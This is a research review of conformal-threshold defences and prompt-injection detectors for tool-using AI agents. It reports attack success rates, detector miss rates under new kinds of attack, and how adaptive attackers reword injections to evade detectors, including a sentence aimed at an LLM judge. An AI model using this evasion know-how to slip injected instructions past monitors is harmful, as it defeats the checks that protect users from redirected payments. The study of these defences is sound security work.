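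Strictness alone doesn't explain the lower attack success rate of role-specific thresholds, because the imitation of FIDES blocked almost the same share of harmless fields and still let some attacks through. But when the defence rejected flagged calls, agents completed more than twice as many tasks with the FIDES imitation as with role-specific thresholds. The difference may come from how the blocked fields were distributed across calls. A rejected call can ruin a task however many of its fields were flagged, so blocked fields do more damage when they are spread over many calls than when the same number are concentrated in a few.

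The loss in completed tasks was similar on GPT-4o-mini, the model in the adaptive test. With a 1% budget and no adaptive attacker, the agent completed 26.4% of its tasks under the single fixed threshold. It completed 7.1% under role-specific thresholds, or 18.8% if the defence could replace flagged values with trusted ones.

These tests are less informative about how often role-specific thresholds would block a genuine account number. Between 85% and 94% of the target fields were under attack, so a set of 300 would contain only 18 to 45 that were not. In an office, most account numbers are genuine, so most of the harm would come from blocking those.

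### What replayed recordings cannot test

Replayed recordings don't show how the attacker or the agent would respond to a block. In the invoice case, the thief would notice that no money had arrived and could send a different email. Rahman and colleagues leave live tests to future work.

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) measured how much testing with replayed attacks can overstate a defence's protection. It studied models that return a structured decision instead of calling tools. Prompt-based defences blocked 41% to 57% of replayed attacks, but most lost about half of that protection when the attacker searched again with each defence in place. A gate that checked only where information came from blocked every attack, because its output never depended on what the attacker wrote. The provenance score lies somewhere between these two kinds of defence, because it measures origin by comparing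 text that the attacker can change.

The attacker in the first test was also fairly weak. It chose from a few existing prompts, a much smaller search than the one by Nasr and colleagues, which often got past PIGuard even though that detector had stopped every fixed attack. A defence that lets nothing through in a limited test can still fail badly in a harder one. The test of ARGUS by Weng and colleagues gave the attacker more help, including a record of why the defence had rejected parts of each original attack. Rewriting the attacks helped mainly when they arrived in a message that was already a legitimate part of the task.

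Even with zero violations, a tester needs at least 149 independent target fields to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is within a 2% budget. That conclusion would apply only to attackers who select prompts in the same way from a similar collection. Rahman and colleagues claim a guarantee only when calibration and test cases are exchangeable or after recalibration, so their guarantee does not cover a frozen threshold against an attacker who selects prompts, even if the threshold holds in testing.

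### Evidence from other researchers

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a direct attack on role-specific conformal thresholds. The closest attack on a conformal guarantee is in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), where the adversary leaves the question unchanged and influences a model through messages from other models. That attack doesn't involve tool calls.

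Fan and colleagues provide some independent evidence that treating roles differently helps, from live AgentDojo runs without conformal calibration. When they required every field to come from a trusted source, the agent completed 14.4% of its tasks and the defence stopped every attack. When they allowed outside text in every field, the agent completed 18.6% and the defence stopped 92.6% of attacks. With rules that differed by role, the agent still completed 18.6% and the defence stopped 96.3%. But AgentDojo has only 27 attacker goals, so the gap between 92.6% and 96.3% is a single attack. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defence.

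More recent studies have tested live agents against attacks that change only the values in a tool call. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 144 pairs of clean and attacked tasks on top of AgentDojo. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 93.1% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B and 57.6% on GPT-4o. CaMeL with its policies switched on reduced these rates to 0.7% and 2.1%, but the agents completed only 43.8% and 39.6% of clean tasks, about half as many as without a defence.

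Their own defence, AuthorityFlow, decides which sources may determine which facts for the user's request. It then traces each proposed value to the text that supports it and blocks the call if that source lacks the authority. In the refund case, this would let the order record, but not the buyer's evidence, set the amount. The provenance score can't make that distinction. With Qwen3.6-27B, AuthorityFlow reduced the attack success rate to 9.0%, and the agent completed 82.6% of clean tasks, compared with 90.3% without a defence. This is a much better balance between blocking attacks and completing clean tasks than role-specific thresholds achieved, although AuthorityFlow let more attacks through and the models, tasks and attacks were different.

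In the same experiment, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack when AuthorityFlow only blocked. It completed 58.3% when AuthorityFlow also proposed a corrected value and checked it in the same way, with no increase in successful attacks.

A defence can also withstand one kind of adaptive attacker but offer little protection against tampering with fields. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make, on a live agent running Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten attack designed against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used a single attack template and did not test optimised attacks.

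By contrast, Zhang and colleagues tested a defence of the same general kind against attacks that alter an outcome within the user's own task. The attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with the defence and 17.0% without it, because the altered calls used tools that the task required. In 38 of their 90 cases, the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email or a note on how a dispute was resolved. Role-specific thresholds would not stop those attacks if the defender set no limit on content fields.

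## Can a conformal guarantee be made to hold under attack?

A conformal guarantee can survive an attack if the defender can limit how far the attacker moves the detector's score. Researchers have developed ways to do this mainly for image classifiers, where the attacker changes pixel values by small amounts. Emails and tool calls are harder to protect because an attacker can rewrite the whole text.

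### Prediction sets and coverage

With conformal prediction, a classifier that sorts photographs of animals returns a set of labels instead of the usual single label. The set contains every label whose score, which measures how badly the label fits the image, is at or below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using labelled calibration images. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. With a 90% target, coverage is at least 90% on average, provided that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images.

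A defence for agents fits this pattern if it blocks every field whose prediction set contains the label "attack". It then misses an attack only when the set leaves out that label, so 98% coverage on attacked fields is the same as a label-conditional budget of 2% for missed attacks.

Coverage can fall sharply when people alter their inputs. Csillag and colleagues calibrated a spam classifier to 90% coverage, then simulated spammers who changed their emails' measured features to avoid the spam label. Coverage fell to 15%.

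### Widening the threshold

Let *q* be the threshold calibrated on unaltered cases, and suppose that no alteration the attacker can make changes any score by more than *c*. Raising the threshold to q + c preserves the original guarantee:

1. Before the attack, the true label scores at or below *q* at least 90% of the time.
2. The attack raises that score by at most *c*.
3. The true label therefore still scores at or below q + c at least 90% of the time.

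In this invented example, *q* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.10:

| Label | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Dog (true label) | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Wolf | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.88 |

At the original threshold, the set contains fox and dog before the attack but only fox afterwards. At a threshold of 0.70, the set still contains dog after the attack, but it also contains wolf. Robustness requires larger sets, but a set that contains every label is useless even though it is always right.

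In the invoice case, a high score means that a field looks suspicious, so the defender lowers the threshold instead. If alterations can reduce a score by at most 0.10, a threshold just below 0.35 still blocks every altered field that a threshold just below 0.45 would have blocked before the alteration. It also blocks the genuine account numbers that score between the two thresholds.

This guarantee covers every permitted alteration at once, so an attacker gains nothing by trying a thousand small changes to one email and sending the best. But step 1 still requires the unaltered attack to resemble the calibration attacks, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who starts from a new kind of email, however little they alter it.

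### Ways to limit the change in the score

For images, researchers usually measure the size of an alteration by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. The attacker may make any alteration up to a chosen size, the radius *r*. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.02 lets the attacker change one colour value in one pixel by about five of its 256 levels, or change many values by less.

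Gendler, Weng and colleagues introduced robust conformal prediction in 2022, using randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their scores. Two nearby inputs produce noisy copies that largely overlap, so their averages can't differ by much. After the averages are rescaled, those of two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most r/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the original method did not correct for the error in estimating the average from a limited number of copies. Later versions, including CAS, did.

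Formal verification calculates limits on a network's output across all permitted alterations, without random sampling. It requires access to the network's weights. For larger networks, the calculation takes a lot of computing power and the limits are loose, which makes the prediction sets bigger than they need to be.

Massena and colleagues instead train a network so that its output can't change faster than its input. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between the two changes. If it is *L* for the network and *M* for the formula that turns the output into a score, then

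c = L × M × r.

For example, with L = 1, M = 2.5 and r = 0.02, *c* is 0.05. The defender needs no extra runs of the network. This approach is limited for agents because language models rely on attention, and attention-based networks, unlike most other designs, don't have a Lipschitz constant.

Two methods from 2025 reduce the computation that smoothing needs. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, replace the average with a simpler quantity, the share of noisy copies that score above a cut-off. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their method, BinCP, needs about 150 copies per image, while earlier methods needed about 10,000. It also needs only one robustness calculation for the whole calibration set, while CAS needs one per case.

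RCP1, from Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, uses a single noisy copy. It limits the fall in coverage directly, without limiting the change in any particular score. For Gaussian noise, the defender calibrates to a stricter coverage level,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(target) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a defender who wants 90% coverage under attack calibrates to 96.3%. One who wants to miss at most 2% of attacks calibrates to a limit of about 0.5%.

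| Method | What the defender needs | What the guarantee covers | Reported set sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (CAS) | Many noisy copies | Every alteration within the radius | All 1,000 labels on ImageNet |
| Verification | The weights of a fairly small network | Every alteration within the radius | Larger than with the Lipschitz method; too slow for ImageNet |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | A specially trained network | Every alteration within the radius | 111 of 1,000 labels on ImageNet |
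| BinCP | About 150 noisy copies | Every alteration within the radius | As small as CAS, with far fewer copies |
| RCP1 | One noisy copy | Alterations within the radius, on average over the noise | Similar to BinCP with 64 to 128 copies |

The ImageNet figures come from Massena and colleagues, who used a radius of 0.02 and a 90% target. They ran CAS with 1,024 noisy copies, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that its sets grow sharply with fewer than 2,000, so part of the gap may come from that choice. Even in the better result, each picture has 111 candidate labels. Coverage there was 97.4%, so the sets were larger than the target required. On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues report smaller sets than both verification and the Lipschitz method. These comparisons used different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the certificates.

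RCP1's main advantage is speed. On 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model, it took under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break RCP1's coverage. Drawing fresh noise for every input prevents this, but then an attacker can resend a blocked input unchanged, since the new noise may let it through.

RCP1 also extends to conformal risk control, the rule that Rahman and colleagues use for tool calls. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this extension on street scenes, where a model marks the area that might contain pedestrians and should miss at most 15% of their pixels. Pedestrians occupied less than 2% of the picture. Making the guarantee robust at a radius of 0.06 increased the marked area from 19% to 25% of the picture.

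A defender who finds the larger sets unacceptable can keep the ordinary threshold and calculate how far coverage could fall under attack. Massena and colleagues found an error in an earlier theorem by Gendler and colleagues for calculating this, similar to testing a threshold on the data used to choose it. Massena and colleagues' version uses a separate labelled sample and holds for all radii simultaneously.

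### Calibrating on attacked examples

The defender can also attack the calibration cases and set the threshold from the results. This avoids having to calculate *c*, and the usual guarantee holds if the real attacks are exchangeable with the simulated ones.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the real attack is stronger or weaker than the one simulated during calibration. They used four image collections and a 90% coverage target, and measured an attack's strength by the largest change it may make to any pixel value. Simulating a stronger attack during calibration made the threshold more lenient and raised coverage, while a stronger attack during testing lowered coverage. Coverage therefore falls below the target if the real attack is much stronger than the simulated one, and exceeds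 the target, with larger prediction sets than necessary, if the real attack is much weaker.

Since a defender seldom knows the attacker's strength, Qian and Xing ask which strengths keep coverage within a chosen tolerance, such as 88% to 92%. Their theory gives a range whose width is proportional to

tolerance / (sensitivity × density),

where the sensitivity is how fast the score changes with the input and the density measures how many calibration scores lie near the threshold. A detector whose score changes slowly therefore tolerates a larger error in the guess. In the theory, calibrating on stronger attacks moves this range upwards without widening it. In their experiments the range also widened. The theory is an approximation for very small attacks, which may explain the difference.

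These tests varied the attack's strength, but calibration and testing both used the same simple method, which changes the image in a single step. An attacker who searches for longer could do more damage with the same maximum pixel change, so matching the strength doesn't guarantee that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable. Qian and Xing also report that a preliminary run of the 2022 smoothing method failed to keep its coverage under one of their attacks. This doesn't contradict the method's theorem, because the attack could change every pixel slightly, and on a CIFAR image those changes can add up to a distance of about 1.7.

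### Attacks that make the defence block too much

An attacker can also leave coverage intact and make the sets too large to use. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that does this without knowing the threshold or the coverage target. Any set that contains the true label must also contain every label that fits the image better, so the attack alters the image to make as many wrong labels as possible fit better than the true one. This enlarges the set at any threshold that still admits the true label.

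For an agent, the corresponding attack makes the defence block actions needlessly. The attacker plants text that makes genuine fields look suspicious, and the defence withholds the invoice payment or asks the user to approve it. The provenance score may be vulnerable to this attack, because outside text that resembles a genuine value raises that value's score. No altered field gets through, so the violation rate doesn't change, and the damage appears only as over-intervention.

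Lowering the threshold to protect against evasion makes it easier for an attacker to get genuine fields blocked. Suppose planted text can raise a genuine field's score by 0.10. With the threshold just below 0.45, the attacker can block genuine fields that would otherwise score 0.35 or more. If the defender has lowered it to just below 0.35, the attacker can block those that would otherwise score 0.25 or more. Users who receive many false alarms may also start approving requests without reading them, which would help an attacker who wants to steal money.

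### Why rewritten text has no small radius

A small radius makes sense for images because changing a few pixel values slightly leaves a photograph of a dog looking like a dog. Text has no equally natural measure of distance. Changing one digit in an account number sends the money to someone else, while an attacker can reword an entire email and still request the same payment.

A radius can be defined for discrete data. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski describe one for data made of zeros and ones, where the attacker may switch a limited number of zeros to ones and a limited number of ones to zeros. A defender could similarly limit the number of words added and removed. The mathematics would work, but the limit would describe someone tampering with an existing message, whereas the thief in the invoice case writes the hidden text and can replace all of it.

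Without a limit on rewriting, *c* may be as large as the whole range of the score. For a score between 0 and 1, that means lowering the threshold by up to 1, which at the extreme blocks everything. The argument for lowering the threshold is still valid for text, but the defender would have to find a useful value of *c* some other way.

One way to make the guarantee hold is to restrict what the attacker can influence. If a detector's score depends only on information the attacker can't change, such as whether an account number appears in a protected supplier register, *c* is zero and the threshold doesn't need widening. Numerical fields may be an intermediate case, because the difference between two payment amounts is a meaningful distance. But a limit on that difference holds only if another part of the system enforces it.

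### Calibrating against the best of ten candidates

A defender can instead limit the number of candidates an attacker chooses from. Suppose that the attacker draws ten independent candidates from the same distribution as the calibration attacks and sends the one with the lowest score. To keep the chance that at least one passes to 2%, each candidate's chance *q* must satisfy

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ ≤ 0.02, so q ≤ 1 − 0.98^(1/10) ≈ 0.20%.

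Because of the 1/(n + 1) minimum, certifying the 0.20% limit takes 495 attacked fields, compared with 49 for an ordinary 2% budget. The threshold must be below the lowest of the 495 scores. The defender would need about 1,480 attacked fields without a violation to establish, with 95% confidence, that one particular threshold meets the limit.

Without the assumption of independence, the simple limit of 10 × *q* applies, and the largest allowed *q* is exactly 0.2%. That takes 499 attacked fields, only four more than with the assumption.

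The defender could also imitate the attacker's selection by generating ten candidates for each of 49 calibration cases and keeping only the lowest-scoring candidate in each group. An ordinary 2% budget on these 49 selected attacks gives the same protection if the real attacker selects in the same way. Generating these 490 candidates takes about as much work, but the candidates within each group do not have to be independent.

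Either version covers only the number of candidates the defender planned for. If each candidate passes 0.20% of the time and the candidates are independent, the results are:

| Candidates the attacker tries | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 18.3% |

The number of candidates has the same role as attack strength in Qian and Xing's experiments, except that it has no obvious upper limit. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can easily generate another 90 candidates, while the defender has to find or simulate thousands of attacks to keep up.

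### Attackers who respond to the new threshold

Recalibration works only until the attacker adapts to the new threshold by searching longer or trying another method. Two lines of research try to account for this adaptation during calibration.

In strategic conformal prediction, Csillag and colleagues list the alterations people might make, find the most damaging one for each calibration case, and set the threshold from those worst scores. For the spam classifier, this restored coverage from 15% to 91%. But the average set grew by 1.06 labels, and the problem has only two, "spam" and "not spam". The filter can't decide from a set that contains both. When they trained the classifier to expect alterations, coverage was 90% and the average set grew by only 0.38 labels, so the better model avoided much of the loss in usefulness.

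The list can come from a simulated search in which the attacker repeatedly tries several small changes and keeps the best. Csillag and colleagues varied the number of rounds in calibration and testing. Calibrating for more rounds than the attacker used gave full protection, but calibrating for fewer rounds generally didn't, unless the simulated search had already gone so far that further rounds changed little. They suggest that a language model could simulate people's behaviour, and this would suit emails better than simulating small numerical changes. The defender would still be protected only against attacks like those the simulator produces.

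Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, address the response to the threshold more directly. "Performative" means that a decision rule changes the data it is applied to, as when loan applicants adjust their behaviour to a bank's policy. Their method starts from a threshold so strict that no harm gets through. The defender collects labelled cases under that threshold, loosens it slightly, and repeats. A step that loosens the threshold by *d* is allowed only if

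measured risk at the looser threshold + statistical margin + τ × d ≤ α.

The last term on the left allows for people's response to the step, and τ must be at least the fastest rate at which the losses can shift as the threshold moves. Suppose α is 2%, the measured risk and the margin are 0.5% each, and τ is 0.5. That leaves 1% for the last term, so the threshold can move by up to 0.02. If the assumption about τ is right, every threshold along the way meets the budget with a chosen probability, so the defender doesn't have to learn from a period of excessive harm.

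Li and colleagues tested this on simulated loan applications, where applicants could lower their risk score by 0.3 whenever that would get them approved. With a large enough τ, the method kept the risk within its limit at each step. But the limit was 30%, and each step used 2,000 labelled cases. A 2% limit would leave much less room for the statistical margin.

The assumption about τ is also harder to justify for attackers than for loan applicants. Suppose an attacker has an email that scores 0.36. While the threshold is 0.35, the attacker sends nothing, and the defender's data contain no sign of the attack. When the threshold reaches 0.37, the attacker sends a thousand copies. The risk jumps after a very small change in the threshold, and no moderate value of τ allows for that. If the defender chooses τ large enough to cover such jumps, the method may never leave its starting point, which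 for an agent means blocking every field the method is meant to protect.

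## Does a threshold set on known attacks catch new kinds of attack?

A threshold set on known attacks often misses new kinds. In one test of three published detectors, each detector's threshold stayed fixed while the kind of attack changed, and the miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. Recalibration can correct a badly placed threshold, but it can't help when the new attacks get the same scores as harmless text.

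### One threshold, several kinds of attack

In *Confidently Wrong*, Md Anas Biswas tested ProtectAI's classifier and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2. He set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless prompts, so that about 1% of those prompts would raise an alarm. Bista and colleagues calibrated their email filters in much the same way, and the method places no limit on missed attacks. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to other collections of text.

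Only three of the five shifts he lists are new kinds of attack. Of the other two, one is the collection he calibrated on and one contains no attacks. The first new kind is jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules. The other two are indirect injections, placed at the end of an email or a table. Some insert scams or misinformation, while others "hijack" the answer by changing its form, for example by making the model encode or reverse its text.

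| | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Direct injections (calibration collection) | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Indirect, harmful content | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Indirect, hijacked answer | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | |
| Calibration prompts | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Prompts from the jailbreak collection | 1% | 17% | 20% |
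| Emails and tables | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| Prompts containing typical attack words | 46% | 19% | 13% |

Because the limit on false alarms was strict, all three detectors missed more than half the attacks even in the calibration collection. New kinds of attack weren't always harder to catch. The larger Prompt Guard missed fewer scams and misinformation attacks than direct injections.

The false-alarm limit also did not hold for emails and tables. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 40% of the harmless ones but only 31% of those with hijack attacks hidden in them.

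The indirect results come from 60 harmful and 150 hijack attacks in one collection, BIPIA, and what counts as an attack is debatable. Biswas removed ordinary instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, because a detector may be right to pass them. Biswas also gives translating a response as an example of an ordinary instruction, but the hijack group still includes translation attacks. The two larger detectors missed 83% and 90% of those translation attacks. Removing them would lower the overall miss rate for those detectors only from 69% to about 65%.

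In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar weakness using a much larger benchmark that includes BIPIA. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of the benchmark's indirect attacks, and ProtectAI's classifier caught 8%.

### Missed attacks that score almost zero

Biswas also measured how harmless the missed attacks looked to the detectors. If *p* is the score a detector gives a text, read as the probability of an attack, then

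severity = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks.

A severity near 1 means the detector rated the attacks it missed as almost certainly harmless. For example, three missed attacks that scored 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would give a severity of 0.98. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it, even though miss rates varied enormously.

The low thresholds largely explain this consistency. A missed attack scores below the threshold *t*, so its severity can't fall below 1 − t. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, so any miss by the larger Prompt Guard has a severity of at least 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, between two and thirty times lower than the threshold. The misses do cluster near zero, but that can't be inferred from the severity figures alone.

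These low scores weaken the common safeguard of sending doubtful cases to a person. An attack that scores 0.001 doesn't look doubtful, so it would go through without review.

### When recalibration helps and when it can't

If attacks score low but harmless texts score even lower, the defender can recalibrate by lowering the threshold to a value between them. No threshold will separate the two if their scores have the same distribution.

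Biswas checked this by setting each threshold again on the harmless emails and tables, with the same 1% limit on false alarms. The results for hijack attacks were:

| Detector | ROC-AUC | Missed at the frozen threshold | Missed after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.42 | 69% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.63 | 69% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.59 | 97% | 100% |

Recalibration made every threshold more lenient, which brought false alarms back to 1% but let nearly every attack through. A score unrelated to attacks would perform about as well, since it would miss 99% of them at that false-alarm rate. Calibrating on labelled hijack attacks instead would limit the misses, but if the score were unrelated to attacks, it would also block almost every harmless document.

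The result was different for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that Biswas prompted to judge whether a text contained an injection. At its frozen threshold, this judge missed 81% of hijack attacks, but its ROC-AUC was 0.91, so it still tended to rank attacks above harmless documents. It flagged only 0.1% of those documents, which left room for a threshold that flags more texts while staying within the 1% limit. Recalibration should therefore help, though the ROC-AUC alone can't show by how much.

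The judge has its own weakness, because it can follow instructions in the text it is judging. When Biswas added a sentence addressed to the judge, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81% on about 210 attacks. The same sentence made the two larger classifiers catch far more attacks, apparently because it resembled a typical injection.

The choice of calibration data can matter as much as the choice of detector. Biswas calibrated the larger Prompt Guard separately on four collections of harmless text, each time with a 1% limit on false positives, and tested it on the same scam and misinformation attacks. It missed 22%, 68%, 85% or 100% of them, depending on the collection, though a vendor could truthfully report a 1% false positive rate for all four versions.

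How different a new kind of attack looked from the direct injections didn't predict whether the detectors would miss it. Biswas trained a classifier to tell each new kind from the direct injections, and it separated them almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Jailbreaks were as easy to tell from direct injections as the other attacks were, yet the detectors caught most jailbreaks. A ROC-AUC of 0.99 also implies a total variation distance of at least 0.86 between the two kinds of text, so a bound that adds this distance to the risk budget would be nearly useless.

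### How calibration error can hide confident misses

Testers usually pool attacks and harmless texts when they measure calibration error. They sort all the texts into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its texts that are attacks. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

pooled error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|,

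where n_b is the number of texts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Biswas proves that confident misses can disappear in this average:

1. Suppose that the detector misses *m* attacks, each with a score of at most ε. The severity of these misses is at least 1 − ε.
2. If one of those texts had been harmless instead, the share of attacks in its bin would have been lower by 1/n_b.
3. The bin has weight n_b/N, so that one text can change the pooled error by at most 1/N.
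4. All *m* misses together can therefore add at most m/N.

Ten missed attacks can add at most 0.01 to the pooled error in a set of 1,000 texts and at most 0.0001 in a set of 100,000, although the detector is just as wrong about each attack. If the detector scores harmless texts accurately, adding enough of them can bring its pooled error arbitrarily close to zero.

The larger Prompt Guard's results on scams and misinformation fit this closely. Its pooled error was 0.062, and its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The attacks were 60 of the 838 texts, so an average error of 0.907 on them comes to about 0.065 when spread over all 838.

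But this was also the detector's best result on indirect attacks, with only 22% missed. Most of the attacks had very low scores, as the 0.907 indicates, but most still exceeded the threshold of just 0.004. Conformal calibration depends only on the order of the scores, so it can work well even when the scores are poor estimates of probability. The error on attacks matters to anyone who reads a score of 0.01 as a 1% chance of attack, but a defender who only compares scores with a threshold needs the miss rate at that threshold.

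### What the detectors respond to

To find out why the detectors missed so many indirect attacks, Biswas varied the wording of an instruction and where it appeared. Some instructions asked for something harmful, while others only changed the form of the answer and used harmless words. Each appeared once on its own and once inside an ordinary document. The average scores were:

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
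|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A good detector of indirect injection should score an instruction higher when it appears in a document where it doesn't belong. Instead, the scores mostly fell. ProtectAI's score for harmlessly worded instructions dropped to about a seventh of its original value.

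To test whether longer inputs caused this drop, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with either a coherent document or meaningless filler of equal length. At 600 characters, ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 with the document and 0.600 with the filler, so the instructions looked safe because of the coherent text, not the length.

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. This conclusion fits the larger Prompt Guard well, but not ProtectAI's classifier, which scored standalone instructions higher when their wording was harmless. He labels this experiment exploratory and recommends repeating it with other detectors and datasets.

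If the pattern holds more widely, the invoice agent is at risk, because a note giving a supplier's new account number contains no harmful words and sits in a coherent email.

### Whether the missed attacks work

Biswas tested whether models would obey the injected instructions by giving all 210 indirect attacks to two small Qwen models and asking them to summarise the documents, with no other defence in place. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on one model and 43% on the other.

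Missed attacks were about as effective as caught ones. For the two larger detectors, 38% to 44% of missed attacks worked, compared with 37% to 46% of caught ones. These two detectors had let through 53% to 68% of all the attacks that worked, and the small Prompt Guard had let through 97% or more. Success in this test usually meant an altered summary, such as one in another language. The models had no tools, so the figures don't measure how often such attacks would redirect a payment.

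In a further test, an automated attacker who could see a detector's score reworded 91 of the attacks to lower it:

| | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before rewording | 59% | 65% |
| Missed after rewording | 99% | 87% |
| Worked on the smaller Qwen model before rewording | 38% | 38% |
| Worked after rewording | 15% | 20% |
| Both missed and worked after rewording | 15% | 16% |

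Biswas presents the last row as evidence that the attacker can produce working attacks that the detector passes. But 23% of the original 210 attacks had already got past Prompt Guard and worked on the same model, and 29% had got past ProtectAI and worked. Rewording every attack therefore seems to have left the attacker worse off, because most of the new versions were too weak to influence the model. An attacker could avoid this loss by rewording only the attacks that the detector blocked, or by also testing each version on a copy of the agent. In the studies by Zhan and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues, attackers did much better when they optimised both for getting past the detector and for influencing the model.

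### Harmless texts that score like attacks

New kinds of harmless text can cause as much trouble as new kinds of attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors and tested them alongside four published ones. They judged detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

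Their best detector, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.988 on texts like those in its training data and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it blocked 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions.

Shire and Kim chose those 872 prompts because they mention subjects such as security or system prompts. For example, their simplest detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. The collection is a stress set, so its 31.4% false-alarm rate may be closer to what a security team or a software company would see, and isn't an estimate for an ordinary office.

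The benchmark's targets are an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the 872 prompts. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained met both targets at any threshold, in any of five training runs. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the lowest false positive rates averaged 23% to 28%. In one run of the DeBERTa detector, 32% of the stress prompts scored above 0.9 and 63% scored below 0.1. These errors are false positives, whereas Biswas's were missed attacks, but moving the threshold helps no more here than it did there.

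This result doesn't cover published detectors. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's classifier blocked only 8.3% of the 872 prompts and had an F1 of 0.90. It met the second target and came fairly close to the first, which suggests that training data strongly affects the trade-off.

Additional training data reduced false positives only on text similar to that data. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training set and retrained the DeBERTa detector. On a separate set of 600 harmless prompts they had written in a similar style, the false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1%. On the 872 prompts from public collections, it barely moved, from 31.4% to 31.0%, so testing only on the first set would have made the problem look solved.

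Changes of format also caused false alarms. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless stress prompts in JSON, a format many software tools use for their results, the DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of them. It had flagged 38% of the stress prompts overall in their original form. An agent's input detector routinely reads tool results, so this kind of change is hard to avoid.

Another of their detectors, based on the smaller model DistilBERT, had the opposite problem with computer code. It caught only 44% of attacks phrased in the language of programming, compared with 99% or more of those phrased in medical, legal or financial language.

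The best threshold also varied widely between training runs. Shire and Kim trained the DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed, and chose the threshold with the highest F1 each time. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. This did little harm in practice, because few texts scored between those values, and a threshold of 0.5 for all five versions gave almost the same F1 and false positive rate. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), which appears to be the developers' own evaluation of a detector called Gate, reports less variation. Its thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across five training runs on overlapping data, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%.

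Even if F1 stays stable after retraining, the defender has to calibrate again to keep the conformal guarantee. Retraining changes the scores, so the old calibration scores are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

The attacker in PIDS-Bench uses a fixed range of strategies and gets no feedback from the detector, so the benchmark does not cover optimised attacks or gradual changes in attacks over months.

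### Holding out a whole dataset

Developers usually test a detector by combining several datasets, training on most of the texts and testing on the rest. The test texts are new but come from the same sources as the training texts. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the developer trains on all the datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

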